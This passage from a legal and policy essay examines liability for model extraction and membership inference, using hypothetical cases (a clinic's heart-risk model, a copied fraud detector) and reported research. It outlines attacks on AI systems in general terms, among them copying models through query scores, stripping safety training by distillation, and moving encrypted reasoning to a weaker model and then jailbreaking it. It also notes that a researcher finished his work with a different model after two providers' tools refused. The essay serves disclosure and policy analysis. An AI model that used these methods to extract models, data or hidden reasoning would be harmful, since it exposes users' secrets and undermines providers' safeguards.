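### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A provider that promises to keep training data private and then exposes it through an API may have deceived its customers. Poor security can also be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about hotel guests' stolen card details, an appeals court confirmed that the agency can use this power against companies with weak security.

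The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over extraction through a prediction API, but in January 2024 it warned companies that sell access to models to honour their privacy promises. It can also require a company to delete a model, as it did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo-storage business that had trained face-recognition software on users' pictures. Deletion would stop further leaks from the provider's model but would not affect a copy that an extractor already had. People can't sue under the FTC Act themselves.

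An injured person can sue for negligence, which requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and harm caused by that failure. US state courts disagree about whether organisations have a duty to protect the personal data they hold. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer had to take reasonable care of employees' data stored on its computers, even though criminals had stolen it. The following year, Georgia's highest court refused to recognise a general duty to protect personal information.

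Having to show harm is another obstacle. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over the false marks only for the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses. By the same logic, people will struggle to sue for damages in federal court if an extractor could have inferred their records but did not.

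To decide whether a provider was careless, a judge may compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. In a well-known formula from 1947, Judge Learned Hand called omitting a precaution negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the harm. Suppose a leak of medical records would cause $2 million of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, so a $5,000 precaution that prevented it would be worth taking. If the precaution only reduced the chance to 0.9%, it would reduce the expected harm by only $2,000 a year, and omitting it would not be negligent. A claimant who complains that the provider did not round its confidence values would need evidence that rounding would have substantially reduced the risk.

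### Technical guidance as a measure of care

Judges and regulators rarely know how many decimals an API can safely return, so they may look to technical guidance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), from the American standards agency NIST, classifies attacks and countermeasures. ATLAS, run by the non-profit MITRE, is a similar catalogue that draws on real incidents. OWASP, a community of software-security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

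The British government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on it that year and later a European standard, EN 304 223. The table groups the code and the standard together because their advice on these points is much the same.

| Guidance | Outputs | Query limits | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
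| NIST AI 100-2 | Relies mainly on differential privacy in training to protect records | Lists them, but warns that capable attackers can get round them | Lists detection of suspicious queries, with the same warning |
| MITRE ATLAS | Return less precise outputs | Limit the number and rate of each user's queries | Log inputs and outputs |
| OWASP | Restrict or obscure logprobs and logit bias | Set rate limits and quotas | Log use and look for unusual patterns |
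| UK code and ETSI standard | Check that users cannot work out non-public parts of the model or its training data | Control attacks through an API, for example with rate limits | Log users' actions and analyse the logs |

A provider that set no limits and kept no logs would struggle to explain why it ignored advice that all of these bodies give in some form. The guidance is much less useful for judging a provider that took some precautions, because it gives no numerical thresholds. A provider could round its scores to four decimals and claim to have followed ATLAS, although rounding that lightly did not hinder Tramèr and colleagues' attack. Of the four, the British and ETSI wording on outputs is the most demanding, because it covers what users can work out as well as what the provider has hidden.

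Following common practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost two barges in a storm that its crews would have heard about on a working radio. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court found the company at fault because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

The EU gives some standards more legal force. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard under the AI Act is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. The Commission asked for these standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. Other guidance may still influence judges. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Commission's code of practice could serve as a minimum standard that shapes what is expected of developers around the world. However, the code contains little guidance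 on extraction through queries.

### A clinic's risk model

Suppose a clinic in the EU trains a model on 300 patients with the same inherited heart disease. In January 2027, it puts the model online so that other doctors can estimate a patient's risk of needing hospital treatment. The model returns probabilities to twelve decimal places and accepts unlimited queries from anyone. The clinic keeps no logs and has never tested the model's vulnerability to membership inference.

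Maria, one of the 300, applies for life insurance. The insurer knows her age, some test results and that she went to hospital last spring, but not her diagnosis. It sends her details to the model, which gives the hospital stay a probability of 0.9991. Imitation models that the insurer trained without her record give about 0.93. The insurer concludes that her record was in the training data and that she must have the disease, so it refuses to cover her.

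The insurer may have had less reason to be certain than it thought. Suppose its method correctly flags 20% of the people in the training data and wrongly flags 0.5% of others. If the insurer first put the chance that Maria was one of the clinic's 300 patients at 5%, seeing her flagged should have raised its estimate to about 68%.

Maria has a strong claim against the insurer for using her health data in this way. Her prospects against the clinic are mixed.

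| Claim against the clinic | Likely result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the privacy regulator | Succeeds | Little, because the clinic has no tests to show that its security was appropriate |
| GDPR compensation | Probably succeeds | Proving that the insurer learned of the disease from the model |
| Failure to report a breach | Uncertain | Deciding whether this was a breach and when the clinic became aware of it |
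| AI Act | Fails | The duties for medical devices start in August 2028, and the Act provides no compensation |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Fails | It excludes medical devices and provides no compensation |
| Product liability for lost privacy and the refused insurance | Fails | Neither counts as damage |
| Product liability for a psychological illness | Possible | Medical evidence, a defect and a link between the two |

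In the United States, she could bring a negligence claim in a state that recognises the duty, and the refusal would help her show concrete harm. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, might require the clinic to notify her but would not let her sue.

The clinic's most obvious mistakes may not have caused the harm. Query limits would hardly have mattered, because the insurer trained the imitation models on its own data and needed only one query to test Maria's record. Rounding to two decimals would have turned 0.9991 into 1.00, still clearly different from 0.93. Maria's lawyer should therefore argue that the clinic ought to have tested the model for membership inference and then either returned broad risk bands instead of exact scores or trained the model with differential privacy. If 0.93 and 0.9991 both fell into a "high risk" band, this attack would have failed. The clinic could reply that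 differential privacy would have made a model trained on only 300 patients much less accurate, but it would have more difficulty defending its refusal to use bands.

To determine what caused the leak, an expert could train new versions of the model with and without Maria's record and repeat the attack on each, using exact scores, rounded scores and bands. This works only if the clinic kept its training data and the version of the model that the insurer queried. The expert could show that the attack was possible, but not that the insurer carried it out, and the clinic has no log of the query. Maria's best source of proof may be the insurer. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, she can ask what personal data it holds about her and request any available information about where the data came from.

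## Dividing responsibility among developers, hosts, customers and researchers

Maria's case involved only a clinic and an insurer. Most deployments involve more companies, and after an extraction each can usually name another that might have prevented it. A judge will apply existing law, but companies negotiating a contract and legislators drafting a new law first have to decide who should bear the loss.

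### Four grounds for responsibility

One ground for assigning responsibility is control. A provider decides how precise its model's scores are and who can open an account, while a cardholder whose payments the model checks decides neither. Another ground is foreseeability, meaning whether a party knew or should have known of the danger.

A third ground is the cost of prevention. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent them. The last ground is benefit, since it seems fair that a company that profits from a risky activity should pay for the harm instead of leaving it with people who gained nothing.

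Control and foreseeability help to show who was at fault, but cost and benefit can justify making a company pay even if it did nothing wrong. People often fail to address each other's arguments because they overlook this difference. For example, a provider that says "this wasn't our fault" hasn't answered someone who thinks it should pay because it could have prevented the harm cheaply.

### A copied fraud detector

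Suppose a vendor sells a card-fraud detector to 40 banks through an API. It also gives online shops free trial accounts, which use the same model, accept invented payments and return scores to four decimal places. A gang opens several trial accounts, sends 50,000 invented payments and uses the scores to train a copy of the model. It then uses the copy to test purchases with stolen card details and makes only those that score as safe. One bank loses $3 million refunding its cardholders.

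The gang deserves most of the blame, but the bank will probably never find it. Of the remaining parties, the vendor had the most control, since it designed the trial accounts. It should also have foreseen the attack, which Tramèr and colleagues had described in 2016. Suppose the vendor could have given trial users an older model for $30,000 a year, while each of the 40 banks could have protected itself with a second detector for $50,000. The vendor could then have prevented the loss for far less than the $2 million the banks would have spent in total. The vendor earns fees and the bank suffers less fraud, so comparing their benefits does little to show which is more responsible.

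The bank still has some responsibility, because it learns from its cardholders which payments were fraudulent. If fraudulent payments suddenly start getting low scores, the bank will notice before the vendor can. If it lost $1 million before the pattern was clear and another $2 million while its staff ignored the pattern, it should bear much of the $2 million itself.

Responsibility would be divided differently if the gang had used a key that a bank's employee left in public code. That bank would then have had the most control and the easiest precaution to take, though the vendor could still have noticed the strange traffic. The cloud company hosting the detector would have little responsibility in either case, unless it had agreed to check the accounts.

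The contract may divide the loss differently. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the bank pays $250,000 a year, it could recover at most that much of its $3 million, so it would bear most of a loss that the vendor could have prevented for $30,000. American regulators told banks in June 2023 that using an outside company does not reduce their own responsibility for operating safely. A large bank could negotiate a higher limit for extraction and a promise to keep unchecked callers away from the model, but a small one would probably have to accept the standard terms.

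### A distilled model in a cyberattack

Suppose a company uses false accounts to distil a language model that refuses to help with hacking. The company publishes the student model's parameters, and a criminal uses the student model to break into a hospital's network. This case is hypothetical, but CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese models that replicate the cyber abilities of leading American ones could affect intrusions by groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has targeted American infrastructure.

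The hospital's lawyer could quote the developers' own warnings. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum warned that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little, if any, of the original's safety training, which could increase cybersecurity risk. A developer that publishes such a warning can hardly call the harm unforeseeable. But foreseeing an attack doesn't show that any particular precaution would have prevented it. Judges should also give at least as much weight to what outside researchers had already made known, so that developers don't stop publishing warnings for fear that lawyers will quote them.

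The lawyer could add that the provider chose what to return, which is a good argument when the provider has left a known flaw open. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes testing the encrypted reasoning that OpenAI and Anthropic send to their customers' software. He found that he could copy it from one account's conversation into another's, and in one test the second conversation revealed a social security number from the first. He reported this to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the result, and Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn application developers. Green published his findings in May and advised that encrypted reasoning should work only in its original account and conversation.

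The extractors OpenAI detected in July moved encrypted reasoning between conversations in much the same way. Weijin Research (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that providers had put cost and convenience ahead of security. Their design saved storage and let a conversation continue on a cheaper model when a customer's allowance ran out. Anthropic's first answer was understandable, because the design also meant keeping less customer data and Green himself had not managed to extract whole passages of reasoning. Still, tying the reasoning to one account would have been a sensible precaution after his report.

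The argument from control is much weaker when an extractor collects only ordinary answers, since those are what the provider sells.

A provider's lawyer would argue that the extractor acted deliberately. According to Just Security, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and used disguised third-party routes to get past its restrictions. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the American agencies objected to misused accounts and bypassed controls but accepted distillation itself as legitimate.

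This shows that the extractor is more to blame than the provider, but it does not clear the provider. American courts often hold that a crime doesn't excuse a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against that very crime. More importantly, the extractor also became a developer. It could have added safeguards to the student model or kept the parameters private, so it had the most direct control over what the criminal received.

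The hospital would also have to prove that the copied ability made a difference. The criminal might have succeeded with another open model, or the student model might have learned the skill from its developer's own training. Nobody outside the companies has measured what distillation adds, so the claim could easily fail for lack of proof.

The provider's lawyer would also point out that no known measure stops extraction entirely. A successful extraction therefore doesn't prove carelessness, but the lack of a complete defense doesn't excuse a provider for omitting a cheap measure that would have stopped it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that solving the problem was ultimately "a technical question", according to Semafor. Anthropic wrote that no company could solve it alone. If Brockman is right, more of the responsibility belongs to providers, because they control the technology.

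Finally, liability might lead providers to restrict access. Suppose a provider earns $200 a year from each of a million small customers, or $200 million in total. If it had to pay for all damage done with a copy of its model, one attack causing $500 million of damage would cost it two and a half years of that revenue, and it might decide to serve only large companies it knew well. This is a strong objection to making providers pay regardless of fault, but a much weaker one to a duty to take reasonable precautions, because a provider that took them would owe nothing. For a few very dangerous abilities, restricting access may be the right precaution.

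On balance, the hospital should be able to recover damages from the provider if the provider left open a known flaw that was cheap to fix, and the extractor used it to copy the ability used in the attack. Otherwise, the responsibility lies with the criminal and the company that published the student model. The hospital will probably collect nothing from either, so it needs insurance or public help.

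### What the contracts cover

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under "shared responsibility" terms. Amazon calls its own part security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, machines and basic software. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, such as protecting their passwords and deciding which employees have access.

This division works well when an outsider attacks a customer's data, but it works badly for extraction, because the customer may be the attacker and the model belongs to someone else. The table shows who usually has each duty when a business uses a language model through a cloud host or a reseller.

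| Party | Usual duties | Problem with extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and its safeguards, writes the terms of use | May not see requests sent through a host |
| Host | Secures the machines, manages customers' accounts | Sees only its own part of a campaign |
| Reseller | Pays the provider, deals with its own customers | Earns more when customers send more queries |
| Business customer | Protects its keys, supervises its product's users | Cannot see what other customers are doing |

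Extractors exploit these divisions. Anthropic reported that networks of fraudulent accounts spread their requests across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. Each company may see nothing unusual in its own share of the traffic, even when the pattern would be obvious in the combined traffic. Amazon's promise not to share customers' prompts with a model's developer makes this evidence harder to combine.

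Business customers can't assume that the developer will pay if the protections fail. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that Anthropic's terms disclaim any warranty about its products' security or privacy. Such clauses are common in software contracts, and a court may not enforce them fully, but they make it harder for a hospital or a bank to recover its losses.

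Those most exposed to the harm often have no contract with the party at fault. Suppose 40 banks share a fraud detector, and one loses its API key to a gang that copies the model. The other 39 banks are harmed too, but they have no agreement with the careless bank. Each would have to claim against the vendor, which could reply that it was not responsible for the key. A vendor could address this by promising every customer the same protection against extraction through anyone's account, and recovering the cost from the customer at fault.

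Hosts could also run a developer's detector without handing over any prompts. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for its own business customers, whose content can stay in storage the customers control. Automated systems analyse the content without giving OpenAI's staff access to it, then discard the data and keep only limited signals of abuse. A host could send the developer such signals if its contracts with customers allowed it. Those contracts should state who investigates an alarm.

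### Researchers who find the flaws

Researchers who test a provider's defences have responsibilities too, because a published attack can help extractors as well as the provider. Carlini and colleagues obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting the final layer of two of its models, then checked the results with the company and deleted the data. They also told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, and several others in case a variant worked there. Nine of the paper's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so most other researchers would find it harder to get such approval.

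Green's case was harder because neither company asked him to wait. The July campaign began about a month after his post, which may have given the extractors the idea, though nobody has shown that it did. The post also helped other researchers demonstrate how serious the flaw was. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) built on his work. Before publishing, they told the affected providers, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The providers then blocked the attacks.

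Part of Panfilov and colleagues' research is harder to judge. To measure how much private information the flaw exposed, they decoded 315,320 blocks of hidden reasoning from logs that other people had chosen to put online without being able to read the encrypted parts. The blocks from real users' sessions contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords, among other secrets. The researchers worked in an isolated system and deleted the secrets once software had classified and counted them.

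The scan found that 328 of 6,708 sessions (4.9%) leaked something sensitive, which gave the providers the evidence of harm that Green's report had lacked. But a random sample of 500 sessions would probably have revealed about 25 leaks, enough to show that the problem was real, while exposing far fewer people. Rules for researchers could allow a small sample like this and require approval for a larger one.

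### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies offer a legal and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research, including under computer-access law, and to waive any terms of use that would forbid it. Under the technical safe harbour, they would promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, and to offer a transparent appeal if they do.

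In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not intentionally access other people's data. If a flaw exposed such data, they would have to stop testing, report the flaw and delete every copy of the data. On a strict reading, these rules would not have protected the large scan by Panfilov and colleagues.

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image model reproduced copyrighted work. A promise not to sue would not have prevented these suspensions. It would not have helped Green much either, because OpenAI's coding tool blocked his tests until he uploaded photographs of his driving licence. Later, the OpenAI and Anthropic tools both refused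 to help him extract confidential information, so he finished the work with Moonshot's model, Kimi.

Providers have good reason to be cautious, because an extractor can claim to be a researcher, and some have already abused Anthropic's security research programmes. Longpre and colleagues accept that the two are difficult to tell apart. They suggest letting universities and non-profit organisations approve researchers, who would use the organisation's API keys. The organisation would then be answerable for any misuse. For research on extraction, the approval could also include a query budget and a date for deleting the copied model, terms that would offer little to someone who wanted to build a commercial product.

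Researchers might also publish before a repair is ready. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks to coordinate the timing. This request is reasonable if the company treats the report as a security problem. When it doesn't, as with Green, both sides would at least know when the researcher may publish if there were a fixed deadline.

The companies' programmes also separate security flaws from "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bug bounty in March that rewards reports of answers revealing proprietary reasoning, but excludes jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues combined a security flaw with a jailbreak. They moved encrypted reasoning to a weaker model, then used a jailbreak to make it write the reasoning out. The programme lists OpenAI's proprietary information as a category, but OpenAI would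 probably judge case by case whether a prompt that made a model output a stranger's medical details qualified.

Researchers also need to know who decides whether they acted in good faith. In one version of its bug bounty policy, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide this, though it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow the rules. Longpre and colleagues object to such clauses because a company could use them against unwelcome findings. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, says both sides should look to common practice in security research when they disagree. This standard is fairer but still vague for extraction research, which has few settled customs.

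In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. The safe harbour is voluntary and cannot bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. The policy would probably cover a researcher who showed that a medical model leaked patients' identities, but it might not cover one who tested the model for bias.

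### Public promises since 2022

In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published joint practices for deploying language models. They recommended publishing rules against harmful use and enforcing them with measures such as rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch. They also asked developers to document known weaknesses and share what they learned about misuse. The practices mainly covered misuse of a model's answers, such as sending spam, and did not deal with copying the model. Much of the advice still applies to copying, since rate limits and monitoring also hinder extraction.

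Providers now make more specific promises. Anthropic says it regularly updates its usage policy and detection methods in response to how people use its models. It accepts reports of security flaws through a disclosure policy and bug bounties, and reports of safety problems by email. OpenAI's bounty covers the extraction of hidden reasoning, a target that hardly existed in 2022. However, instead of requiring approval before launch, providers now mostly let customers start at once and check them if something looks wrong.

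These promises give researchers a place to send a report, but having such a place did not help Green much. A provider could also commit to answering within a fixed time and, once a flaw is fixed, to publishing when it first heard of the flaw and why it acted or waited. That record would help a bank or hospital choose a supplier and give a judge some evidence of what the provider knew and when.
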